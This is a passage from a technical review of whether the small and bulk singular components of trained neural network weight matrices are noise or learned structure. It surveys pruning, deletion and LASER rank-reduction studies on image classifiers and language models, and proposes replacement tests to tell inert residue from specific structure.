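Networks that had memorised more wrong labels used more of their spectrum and tolerated less deletion. When Staats and colleagues shuffled 40% of MLP1024's training labels, accuracy on the training images began to fall earlier than with correct labels. It fell earlier still when they shuffled all of them, and other proportions gave results in between.

The network needed the particular values of the random-looking, middle-ranking components that held these labels, because randomly drawn replacements could not contain the labels. This is the clearest case of random-looking components doing something specific in an ordinary trained classifier.

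The small components reduce accuracy on new images when they help the network memorise wrong labels. With 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised MLP1024's test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Shrinking the outlying singular values to undo the inflation caused by noise raised it further.

To measure the typical gain, the team trained networks from ten random starts at each of several levels of label shuffling, from 0% to 80%. Working backwards from the last hidden layer, they used 2,000 held-out images to choose how much to delete from each layer, then measured accuracy on 8,000 other images. The combined filter raised accuracy by about 1 point on average at 20% shuffled labels, and by up to 6 points when more labels were wrong.

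When the team trained the networks for much longer than they needed to fit every training image, deleting components no longer improved accuracy on new images, and accuracy began to fall earlier in the deletions. Staats and colleagues think the longer training mixed the rule and the memorised exceptions across the spectrum. The division they found, with the rule in the largest components and the exceptions in the middle, therefore depends on when training stops.

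The filter did not help VGG19, which was trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. Its accuracy rose by 0.3 points, about six images, on the 2,000 images used to tune the filter, and did not improve on the other 8,000.

### Pruning at the edge of the bulk

Berlyand and colleagues delete singular values below the MP edge while a network is still training. In their main experiments on MNIST digits, the algorithm paused training every seven passes through the data and fitted an MP law to each layer. Where the fit was good enough, it deleted some of the values below the upper edge, from about 23% of them at the first pause to about 93% at the fourth. They warn that deleting all the small values may prevent the network from learning its task, and they found that keeping some of them helped.

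The pruned networks reached about 98.5% accuracy with 43–49% fewer parameters, while the unpruned ones reached only 70–85%. That baseline is very weak, since even a linear classifier does better. The networks replaced negative values with zero even in their final outputs. If the output for one digit is negative for every image, that output receives no gradient and the network almost never chooses the digit. We would expect a network that lost three of its ten digits this way to reach about 70% accuracy.

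The team also reports gains in networks without this final step. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a network reached 89.7% accuracy with pruning and about 84% without it, given the same computing time. Pruning during training seems to have helped networks that were training badly, but this doesn't show that the bulk of a well-trained network is useless. More direct evidence comes from one Fashion MNIST network whose accuracy the team measured immediately before and after each deletion. The accuracy hardly changed, especially early on, when the weights were still mostly random.

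*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* takes the approach to large ImageNet models and is more cautious about the bulk, since it does not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. It compares three ways of setting a vision transformer's weights to zero:

- Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero.
- Direct MP pruning removes or thins out the part of each matrix below the MP edge.
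- SER (sparsify, estimate, restore) removes too many weights, using the MP fit to decide how many each layer can lose, and then restores the most useful ones.

The unpruned model's accuracy was 85.11%. The table gives accuracy after pruning.

| Method | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 84.46% | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Direct MP | 84.55% | 82.57% | 71.53% |
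| SER | 84.55% | 83.27% | 77.94% |

At 70%, SER beat the direct method by more than 6 points. The MP fit was more useful for deciding how much to remove from a layer than what to remove. Layers within one model also differed widely. In one projection matrix, 99.73% of the spectrum lay in the bulk and the MP law fitted almost perfectly, while in another, 73% lay in the bulk and the fit was poor.

These accuracies include one pass of extra training after each round of pruning. A network can relearn something it lost to pruning during that pass, so the accuracies show what it can replace with little training, not what it wasn't using.

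The paper also gives a condition for safe deletion. If deleting part of a layer shifts each class score by at most ε, and the winning class leads by more than 2ε, the prediction cannot change. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian noise with its edge at 2, and an input of length 1, the paper's formula limits the shift at any single output neuron to about 0.25 with probability at least 99.9%.

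This bound may not apply to a real network. Later layers may amplify the shift, and the paper does not estimate by how much in modern transformers. The bound also assumes that the noise is still random once we know the rest of the network. This assumption fails if later layers have adapted to one particular random matrix, as they do in networks with frozen layers.

A related theorem covers networks trained with a penalty on large weights. If a random part of the weights has little effect on the outputs, and training has reached a point where shrinking that part further would not reduce the loss, then that part must already be close to zero. A large bulk that remains at such a point would have more than a little effect on the outputs. Real training may not reach that point, because gradient noise keeps adding randomness to the weights.

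### Small outliers in language models

Staats and colleagues ran a more detailed deletion test on the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They ranked each matrix's singular values and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Without retraining the model, they deleted one decile from all matrices of one type, such as every query matrix, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

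Deleting the top decile did the most damage for every type of matrix. Below that, the types differed:

- In the query, key and value matrices, each lower decile mattered less than the one above it.
- In the attention-output matrices, only a few singular values mattered much.
- In the up- and down-projection matrices, deleting the bottom decile did more damage than deleting deciles from the middle.

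The steady decline in the query, key and value matrices has at least two possible explanations. The bulk may contain learned components, with more of them in the larger bulk components. The decline could also come from a loss of scale, since in a square noise matrix the top decile of components holds about 31% of the sum of squares and the bottom decile almost none.

Loss of scale cannot explain the results for the up- and down-projections. Removing the bottom decile of singular values did more harm than removing a middle one, yet in noise of the same shape (1,024 by 4,096), the bottom decile accounts for only 3.3% of the sum of squares and a middle decile for about 9%.

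These are also the Pythia matrices with outliers below the lower MP edge, and the singular vectors of those outliers overlap with main directions of the activations. Staats and colleagues attribute the difference to the matrices' shapes. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, so the layer passes on little of the input along those directions even before training. In a rectangular matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, and training can lower one to suppress a particular input direction.

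A component with a small singular value s can still contribute a lot to the output if activations are large along its input direction. Suppose activations typically have size 10 along the input direction of a component with s = 0.3, and size 1 along that of a bulk component with s = 1. The first component then adds about 3 to the output and the second only 1, so deleting the component with the smaller singular value removes about three times as much.

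The overlaps vary from layer to layer. In Pythia's block 15, the smallest components of the down-projection don't line up with the activations as they do in block 10. The deletion test removed small components from all blocks at once, so it doesn't show whether the damage came from the blocks with strong overlaps.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, by Staats and colleagues, compares outliers with the bulk more directly. Deleting the outliers, the singular values that depart from random-matrix predictions, raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk. The title's claim therefore applies mostly to small outliers, not to the bulk.

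The attention-output matrices are harder to interpret. Training replaced nearly all of their starting values in the Pythia models that Ding measured, yet removing most single deciles did the model little harm. Gradient noise may have rebuilt their bulk, but the learning could also be spread across the deciles, so that each holds only a small part of it. Deleting the whole bulk at once, with the scale corrected, would be a stronger test.

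Small singular directions also matter at the output of language models, where the unembedding matrix turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) tested ten models. In all of them, a change confined to the smallest singular directions altered the most probable next token more often than random changes of equal length did, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect.

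Directions that contribute almost nothing to the scores directly can still affect them through the normalization before the unembedding. The normalization divides the activations by their overall size, so activity along these directions shrinks every score, which would make the model less confident. This wouldn't by itself change which token scores highest, so some other effect must also be at work.

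### Does fine-tuning make small components important?

Earlier studies of small components in language models disagreed. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Deleting the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values then hurt its performance as much as deleting the second-largest tenth. In work on layer-selective rank reduction, by contrast, removing small components improved the models.

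Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the order of the steps. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards, while the rank-reduction researchers tested their models without further fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues' own test on BERT fits this explanation: deleting the smallest decile did no lasting harm before fine-tuning but sharply reduced accuracy afterwards. In the NeurIPS version, they report that the smallest decile can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

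They conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly through its small components. But if fine-tuning repaired the earlier damage, the difference between the two results reflects that repair and doesn't show where fine-tuning stores what it learns.

Two other observations count against their account. The Pythia model still needed the bottom decile of its up- and down-projections, although it had not been fine-tuned. In some language models, fine-tuning mostly enlarges the top singular values and leaves the rest of the spectrum largely intact. If the same is true of BERT, the small components may matter after fine-tuning because the rest of the network has adjusted to their contribution. Putting the original small components back into the fine-tuned model would help settle this. If accuracy held, fine-tuning had stored little in them.

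The length of fine-tuning may matter too. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, an informal project on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning and mattered less after longer training. The task also seems to matter, since Yu and colleagues found that the smaller half of the singular values contributed almost nothing on four sentence-classification tasks.

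Staats and colleagues warn in their preprint that removing small components from an aligned model, one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour, could erase its alignment. They extrapolate from BERT's accuracy on a single question-answering task and did not test a pruned aligned model's behaviour. The abstract of the NeurIPS version no longer mentions alignment.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning leaves distinctive behaviour in small components, though not the behaviour that the warning concerns. *Shortcuts in the Tail* subtracts the original matrix from the fine-tuned one and deletes the small components of the difference, using three instruction-tuned models and four classification tasks. Classifiers can learn shortcuts, such as treating any mention of a minority group as a sign that a comment is toxic. Deleting the small components reduced reliance on shortcuts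 for every model on every task, by up to a factor of five on a set of online comments. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

The small components of the change are not the same as those of the finished matrix, because a weak change can lie along the strongest directions of the original weights. The result therefore shows that the tail of the change can hold a specific learned behaviour, here an unwanted one, but not that the bulk of the finished matrix holds it.

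### Deleting part of the bulk in larger models

Dewage and colleagues deleted singular values from the attention matrices of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they removed randomly chosen values from below the MP edge, 75% or 100% as many as there were outliers in the same matrix. In Mistral-7B, they removed the outliers. The table shows accuracy before and after. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU.

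| Model and matrices | What they deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four attention matrices | Below-edge values, 75% of outlier count | 76.0% → 73.7% | 45.8% → 35.8% | 79.0% → 77.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all four | Below-edge values, 100% of outlier count | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention-output only | Below-edge values, 100% of outlier count | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% | 81.2% → 79.7% |
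| LLaMA-3-8B, value only | Below-edge values, 100% of outlier count | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |
| Mistral-7B, all four | All outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |

Removing the outliers dropped Mistral's scores to near chance on all three tests. But no model was tested with both outlier removal and bulk removal, so the comparison is between different models. The comparison also controls for the number of deleted components but not their size. In Mistral's query matrices, the outliers account for 87.5% of the sum of squares, and deleting them shrinks the output for a typical random input to about a third of its original size. This shrinkage may cause some of the drop in scores.

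In LLaMA-2-7B, the larger deletion removed 10% of the model's advantage over guessing on HellaSwag, 13% on PIQA and 62% on MMLU. Dewage and colleagues suggest that performance on knowledge tests depends on information spread more broadly across the spectrum.

The most extreme result came from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, where deleting about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each layer (7,013 in total) reduced the MMLU score to chance. Deleting nearly seven times as many from the attention-output matrices lowered the score by only 5.4 points. The value matrices have few outliers, which hold only 43% of the sum of squares, so the bulk holds an unusually large share. By a rough calculation from the average figures, the deletions removed about 15% of the sum of squares from the value matrices and about 8% from the attention-output matrices. Losing 15% shortens a typical output vector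 by about 8%, which seems too little to explain the drop to chance by itself.

The deleted set may have included more than bulk. Dewage and colleagues use only an upper edge, so any component below it could be deleted, including outliers below the lower edge. Staats and colleagues found such outliers in the value matrices of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and their singular vectors overlapped with main directions of the activations. A random selection of 219 components would include about a quarter of these outliers.

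The test scores would also be odd if the model had lost its knowledge. It still scored 77.9% on PIQA, but its MMLU accuracy was between 24.6% and 26.5% in every subject group, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the standard form of MMLU, the model chooses among the letters A to D, while HellaSwag and PIQA compare how probable the model finds each full answer. If the damaged attention layers could no longer connect a letter with its answer, MMLU would fall to chance in every subject even if the model still knew the facts. Scoring the full text of the MMLU answers would distinguish the two explanations.

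Dewage and colleagues say that a fuller study would average over several random selections instead of one. The LLaMA-3 results, like those for LLaMA-2, don't show whether the model needs the particular values it lost, because the deleted components weren't replaced with random ones.

### Truncation weighted by the activations

Engineers who compress language models have run into the same problem on a larger scale. Pretrained weight matrices are nearly full-rank, and plain truncation often harms a model even at modest compression. Many methods need further training to recover the lost performance.

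Recent methods do better by taking the activations into account. Suppose that a truncated matrix W′ replaces W. For an input x, the layer's output changes by (W − W′)x. If C is the average of xxᵀ over typical inputs, then the average squared length of that change is

average of |(W − W′)x|² = sum of squared entries of (W − W′)C^(1/2)

Plain truncation minimises the sum of squared entries of W − W′, which minimises the change in output only if the inputs vary equally in every direction. The weighted method instead decomposes WC^(1/2), truncates that matrix, and multiplies the result by the inverse of C^(1/2). In the example with activations of size 10 and 1, the weighted singular values are 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 1 × 1 = 1, so weighted truncation would delete the second component, whereas plain truncation would delete the first.

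The improvement from weighting supports the interpretation of the Pythia results that a component with a small singular value can matter because its input is large. It also means that the safest components to remove are not necessarily those with the smallest singular values. The criterion is still based only on one layer's output, and later layers may not use all of that output.

Matrices differ in how much truncation they tolerate, so newer methods choose a separate compression ratio for each one. Another approach uses an estimate of the loss's curvature around the trained weights to adjust the remaining singular values so that they compensate for the deleted ones. This reduces the damage without retraining. Some of the harm from plain truncation must therefore come from a mismatch that the surviving components can correct, and only the rest from information unique to the deleted components.

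## Why does removing small components sometimes improve a language model?

Deleting part of a trained language model usually makes it worse or has little effect. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting small components can also raise accuracy without further training. They call the method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Later papers often treat its gains as a sign that small components are noise.

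### How LASER works

LASER changes one weight matrix at a time:

1. Choose a type of matrix, such as the up-projection.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Choose what fraction of the matrix's singular components to keep, from 90% down to 1%.
4. Replace the matrix with its truncated version and leave the rest of the model alone.
5. Measure accuracy on a validation set, which is a fifth of the questions.

Sharma and colleagues repeat this for every combination, pick the one with the highest validation accuracy, and report its accuracy on the other four fifths of the data. Most of their searches cover only the two feed-forward matrices in each layer. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, so the seven fractions they list give 28 × 2 × 7 = 392 candidates for each dataset.

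Testing on separate questions keeps the search from inflating the gain. But the result is for the best of nearly 400 truncations, chosen separately for each dataset, so we can't infer much from it about a typical truncation. For GPT-J, the best layer to truncate ranged from the eighth to the last across datasets.

### What improved and what got worse

Sharma and colleagues studied GPT-J most closely on CounterFact, a set of about 66,000 prompts about facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux (French). Truncating the last layer's up-projection raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, and truncating several layers by different amounts raised it to 29.2%.

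The table gives accuracy before and after the best single truncation for GPT-J, LLaMA-2-7B and RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-J | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
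| Biographies: gender | 87.5% → 93.7% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Biographies: profession | 64.5% → 72.5% | 75.6% → 82.1% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% → 41.8% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases, fell slightly for GPT-J on HotPotQA, and did not change for RoBERTa on TruthfulQA. Loss got worse in six cases: for RoBERTa and GPT-J on both biography tasks, for GPT-J on FEVER, and for LLaMA-2-7B on TruthfulQA. Loss depends on the probability the model gives the right answer, while accuracy on these tasks depends only on whether the model ranks that answer above the other options. On the professions task, RoBERTa's loss rose from 4.91 to 6.44, so the probability of the right profession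 fell from about 0.7% to 0.2% in a typical case, even though the model ranked it above the other professions more often.

Some gains on two-choice tasks may come from the model switching which answer it favours. Before truncation, RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1% on epistemic reasoning, where the only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment". The most likely reason is that both models gave the same label almost every time. Always giving the other label would then score 62.9%, so LLaMA-2-7B's rise to 63.4% may involve little reasoning. Similarly, a model may score 56.2% on TruthfulQA by always giving the same answer, since RoBERTa still scored exactly that after losing 99% of the components of its first up-projection.

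The gender result is harder to dismiss because the biographies describe many men and many women, so GPT-J could reach 97.5% accuracy only by using clues in the text. LASER only removes components of the weights, so probably the model could already detect those clues before the truncation and something in the layer was interfering with their use.

Truncation also made some predictions worse. Sharma and colleagues measured GPT-J's perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, the collection its developers trained it on. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after they truncated an up-projection, and to 4.9 after they truncated a down-projection. The rise to 5.0 means the model gives each correct next token about 4% less probability on average. Truncating feed-forward matrices in GPT-J's early layers increased the loss on CounterFact, and truncation began to reduce it only at around layer 20. Truncating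 attention matrices made little difference.

The gains were largest on rare facts. For each CounterFact question, the team counted the examples in the Pile that mention both the subject and the answer. Most of the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation involved pairs that seldom appear together. As the team removed more components, GPT-J steadily gained correct answers and kept the ones it had gained. Accuracy dipped only when almost no components remained.

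### LASER does not isolate the bulk

A test of the bulk would delete the singular values between the MP edges and keep the outliers. LASER instead keeps a fixed fraction of the largest components, wherever the edges fall. In 10 of the 24 cases in the table, the best fraction was 1%. GPT-J's up-projections have 4,096 singular values, so 1% leaves 40. (A caption in the paper gives four components for CounterFact, which would be 0.1%.) If such a matrix had 300 outliers above the upper edge, keeping 40 components would delete 260 of them along with the whole bulk.

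Sharma and colleagues compared the number of components they kept with each matrix's effective rank, which measures how many components the sum of the singular values is spread across. To calculate it, they divided each singular value by that sum, took the entropy of the resulting fractions, and raised e to that power. A matrix with 40 equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 40. A random matrix shaped like GPT-J's up-projection would have an effective rank of about 3,960. The effective rank of GPT-J's feed-forward matrices was lower in later layers, but still far higher than the number of components that remained in the best truncations.

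Four of the 24 best truncations kept 80% or 90% of the components, so they come closest to testing the smallest ones. They raised accuracy by 0.7 to 8.0 points, but the two largest gains, both for RoBERTa on the biographies, came with a worse loss. Even these truncations do not isolate the bulk, because the smallest components can include outliers, as they do in Pythia's feed-forward matrices.

Severe truncation also shrinks the layer's whole output. In a random matrix the size of GPT-J's up-projection, the top 1% of components hold about 2% of the sum of squares, so keeping only those would shrink a typical output to about 15% of its length. A trained matrix would shrink it less, because its outliers hold a larger share. The team did not correct for this, and two of their own checks suggest that it matters. Deleting the layer could give better results than leaving it intact, though not as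 good as truncating it. Setting the smallest weights to zero, without any singular value decomposition, produced a similar gain on CounterFact. Much of the gain may therefore come from shrinking the output of a layer that was harmful on this test, regardless of which weights are removed.

### Interference or a competing answer?

If accuracy rises after a truncation, the deleted components were affecting the model's answers. They may have been adding random interference, or they may have encoded something learned in training, as in the image classifiers whose deleted components stored memorised wrong labels.

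Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as denoising, but their observations suggest that the components it removes have a more systematic effect than noise would. On questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation, the intact model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". Random noise should push the answers to different questions towards unrelated words. It should also make answers flip back and forth as more components are removed, which did not happen.

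The team also tried deleting the large components instead of the small ones. On the same questions, the model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. The team suggests that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word.

However, the earlier layers could have narrowed the answer down to the right type without the small components. The model's other layers were intact, and each layer adds its output to the running activations instead of replacing them.

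### How a feed-forward layer learns a generic next word

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain where a competing answer could come from. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a natural continuation whatever came before "to". A model can learn this pattern, which they call a distributional association, from the last word alone. Predicting "Mary" requires finding a name earlier in the text. They argue that feed-forward layers tend to learn the associations, while attention finds the relevant earlier words.

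They tested this on a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 65 characters plus one generic token. One character serves as a trigger. For each sequence, they draw a target character at random. Every time the trigger appears, the next token is the target half the time and the generic token half the time. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model predicts what comes next. To identify the target, the model has to look at what followed earlier triggers. The generic token is the same in every sequence, so the model can predict it without looking back.

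The trained model predicted the generic token with a probability of about 0.5, as its training data required. When Chen and colleagues deleted the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the targets that followed earlier triggers and to skip the generic tokens. When they deleted the first feed-forward layer instead, the model mostly predicted the generic token. The damage from truncating GPT-J's early layers fits this pattern.

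Their theory covers the first training step of a simpler model, with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. All weights start at zero, so the model gives each of the 66 tokens a probability of about 1.5%. In the data, the generic token follows the final trigger 50% of the time, and any particular character follows it about 0.8% of the time, because the target changes between sequences. The first update therefore raises the generic token's score strongly and lowers every other score slightly.

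The feed-forward layer receives this signal directly because its input at the last position always contains the trigger. The attention layer starts by averaging over every position, which dilutes the signal by a factor of about the vocabulary size. To learn the association reliably, the attention layer needs a number of examples proportional to the vocabulary size, while the number the feed-forward layer needs barely grows with vocabulary size.

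A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token, the next update makes attention favor the targets. According to an appendix, a related derivation relies on the generic token being rarer in the text than other tokens, and would give the opposite result if that token were more common. "The" is the most common word in English, so the theory does not fully carry over to real text.

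*How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) reports a similar split in a comparable model. After enough training, the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token and attention predicts the true one. In pretrained models, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces part of the suppression of correct answers to the final feed-forward layer, which favours "safe" predictions. According to the paper, favouring frequent words helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong. The evidence for the link to word frequency comes only from GPT-2 models, but subtracting a fixed vector from the final activations reduced the suppression in other models too.

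### A small component with a learned job

In the experiments with feed-forward layers, the generic association belongs to a whole layer, so those experiments do not explain why it would sit in small components. Chen and colleagues address this by removing the feed-forward layers, which forces one matrix to store both kinds of information. Their proof covers a minimal case with two inputs, each with its own correct answer, which a generic token replaces some of the time.

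Suppose the generic token appears 30% of the time. Late in training, the matrix of scores could look like this:

| Input | Score for answer 1 | Score for answer 2 | Score for the generic token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | −4.85 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −4.85 | 2.85 | 2.00 |

The softmax turns the scores for input 1 into probabilities of 70% for the correct answer, 30% for the generic token, and almost none for the wrong answer. The matrix has two singular components. The larger, with a singular value of 7.69, distinguishes the inputs by adding 3.85 to the correct answer's score and subtracting 3.85 from the wrong answer's. The smaller, with a singular value of 3.46, subtracts 1 from each answer's score and adds 2 to the generic token's for both inputs.

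Deleting the smaller component raises the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 98%, so the component counts as harmful on a test that accepts only the correct answer. But it helps fit the training data, and deleting it nearly doubles the average loss on that data, from 0.61 to 1.18. The component is also specific, since a random replacement would be unlikely to favour the generic token for both inputs.

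The example has no bulk, so it can't show that a real bulk stores such associations. The effect was also weaker in Chen and colleagues' small transformer without feed-forward layers than in the proof. Keeping 5% of the components of part of the first value matrix improved the predictions a little, but keeping 1% ruined them.

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues then applied LASER to Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, using the prompt "Madrid is located in". They kept 1.25% of the components of the last layer's up-projection. The table gives the probabilities of the five most likely next words.

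| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

When the full model was left to continue, it wrote that Madrid is located "in the north of Spain", which names the right country. It also predicted "Spain" when given the longer prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". The truncation suppressed a tendency to put other words before the country, which suits ordinary writing but loses points on a test that requires the country immediately. This would also explain why GPT-J got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

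The same mechanism could account for the gains on rare facts. Before truncation, "the" was about 6.3 times as likely as "Spain", and afterwards "Spain" was about 11 times as likely as "the", so truncation multiplied the odds in favour of "Spain" by about 70. This doesn't change the model's top answer for a well-learned fact, because the full model already ranks the correct word above the generic one, but it can move the correct word into first place for a weakly learned fact.

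Scoring probably explains part of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact. Sharma and colleagues let GPT-J produce only one token there, so an answer that began with "the" counted as wrong. LLaMA-2-7B could produce up to ten, and its accuracy rose by only 2 points. But GPT-J also gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it too could produce ten tokens, so scoring can't explain all of its improvement.

The tendency to predict generic words appears early in training. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia-1B during training on 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model began to predict "the" after about 10 updates but preferred the correct name only after about 2,000. Removing the small components of a feed-forward matrix raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

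### Later tests of the gains

The benefit does not carry over reliably to harder tasks. Chen and colleagues tried LASER on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, keeping 2% of the components of one late down-projection and varying the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
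| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt all three with four or eight. Phi-3's gain of 10 points with one example is too large to be chance on a test of 1,319 problems, but the Llama gains of about 1 point could be. The effect may reverse because more examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so truncation only removes components the model still needs. If so, the same components would be harmful under one prompt and useful under another.

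In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) included a control that the original LASER work lacked. They deleted the smaller half of the components in nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 57.8% before and 57.9% after. It reached 58.5% only when they also multiplied the remaining components by 1.03 to restore the matrices' original norm. They attribute this apparent gain to the rescaling, and it is smaller than the variation between their runs. Deleting the largest 1% of components instead lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

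This does not directly repeat LASER. Shihab and colleagues chose the layers from the weights alone, without searching for the truncation that helped most, and this part of their work seems to concern query and key matrices, where Sharma and colleagues also found little benefit. The rescaling factor of 1.03 also implies that the deleted half of the components held only about 6% of the sum of squares. Shihab and colleagues decomposed each attention head separately, and in a random matrix of the same shape (128 by 4,096) the smaller half would hold about 43%. Training had already concentrated these matrices in their larger components, so the result is weak evidence about matrices with a large bulk.

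Two extensions of LASER repeat the view that small components are noise but don't test it. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) compares LASER on GPT-J with a variant that splits each matrix into blocks and uses the similarities between them. On 500 TruthfulQA questions, LASER scored 56.0% and the variant 56.4%, a difference of two questions, which the paper treats as a trend, not a significant result. The baseline for the intact model, 54.9%, comes from Sharma and colleagues' larger test set. Both new scores are also close to 56.2%, which may be what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

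Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, use truncation to decide which weights to fine-tune. They truncate a copy of each matrix, find the largest 5% of entries in the copy, and train only those entries in the original. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 84.66% on a set of commonsense tasks this way, against 83.53% when they trained every weight. They describe the truncation as filtering out noise. The result does not show that the small components are noise, because the truncated copy is used only to choose entries and the fine-tuned model keeps all its small components.

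## How can inert residue be told from spread-out structure?

To find out whether the bulk's specific values matter or others would work as well, an experimenter has to replace the bulk with something else and compare the results. Deleting it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The tests below split the trained matrix into W = S + B, where S contains the outliers on both sides of the fitted MP edges and B contains the bulk. Each test changes only B and keeps the directions of S.

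### Deleting the bulk and replacing it

The deletion test removes B and runs the network with S alone, scaled to restore the typical length of the layer's output on real text. If the tested behaviours don't change, B is inert for them.

The correction can itself do harm when the bulk supplies much of the output. In the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 example with five outliers of strength 6, the factor would be about 2.6 if inputs varied equally in every direction, but only 1.03 if their variance were a hundred times larger along the outliers. Multiplying the outliers by 2.6 could break a network that never needed the bulk, so it helps to run the deletion both with and without the correction. If either version leaves behaviour unchanged, the network can do without the bulk.

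The replacement test runs the network with S + R, where R is a fresh Gaussian matrix with the outliers' directions removed, then rescaled to match B's sum of squares. The experimenter repeats the test with many draws of R.

Replacing B with R is usually a harsher test than deleting B. For an input x, deleting B changes the layer's output by Bx, while replacing it changes the output by (R − B)x. The squared length of the second change is about twice as large because R and B are unrelated. If the network still works better with R than with nothing in B's place, it must need something there, which is good evidence that B is replaceable.

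| Deleting the bulk | Replacing it with a fresh draw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Inert, and the network tolerates noise of this size in this layer |
| Harmless | Harmful | Inert, but the network is sensitive to noise in this layer |
| Harmful | Harmless | Replaceable |
| Harmful | Harmful | Specific, either because training stored something in the bulk or because other layers adapted to its random values |

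Training could easily produce a bulk that is harmless to delete but harmful to replace with a fresh random draw. Suppose that activations have size 10 along some input direction, and that training has reduced a square layer's response to that direction from about 1 to 0.1. The bulk then adds an output of length 1, which may be harmless to remove. A fresh draw would respond at the normal strength and add an output of length 10. The bulk has no function here, but it isn't a typical random matrix, because it responds weakly in a direction where the activations are large.

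Results can also fall between the rows. If replacing the bulk with a fresh random draw undoes half of the harm that deleting it causes, the network probably depends on both the bulk's presence and some of its particular values.

A Gaussian draw is a safer replacement for B than a shuffled copy of its entries, because shuffling would leave any correlation trap in place. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small digit classifier about ten times longer than it needed to generalize. Its test accuracy fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. When they shuffled one of its matrices, taken from shortly before the collapse, the result had an eigenvalue of about 10^6.5, although the edge of the fitted MP law could not have been above 4. Using a matrix like that as the replacement would harm almost any network.

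### Replacement experiments so far

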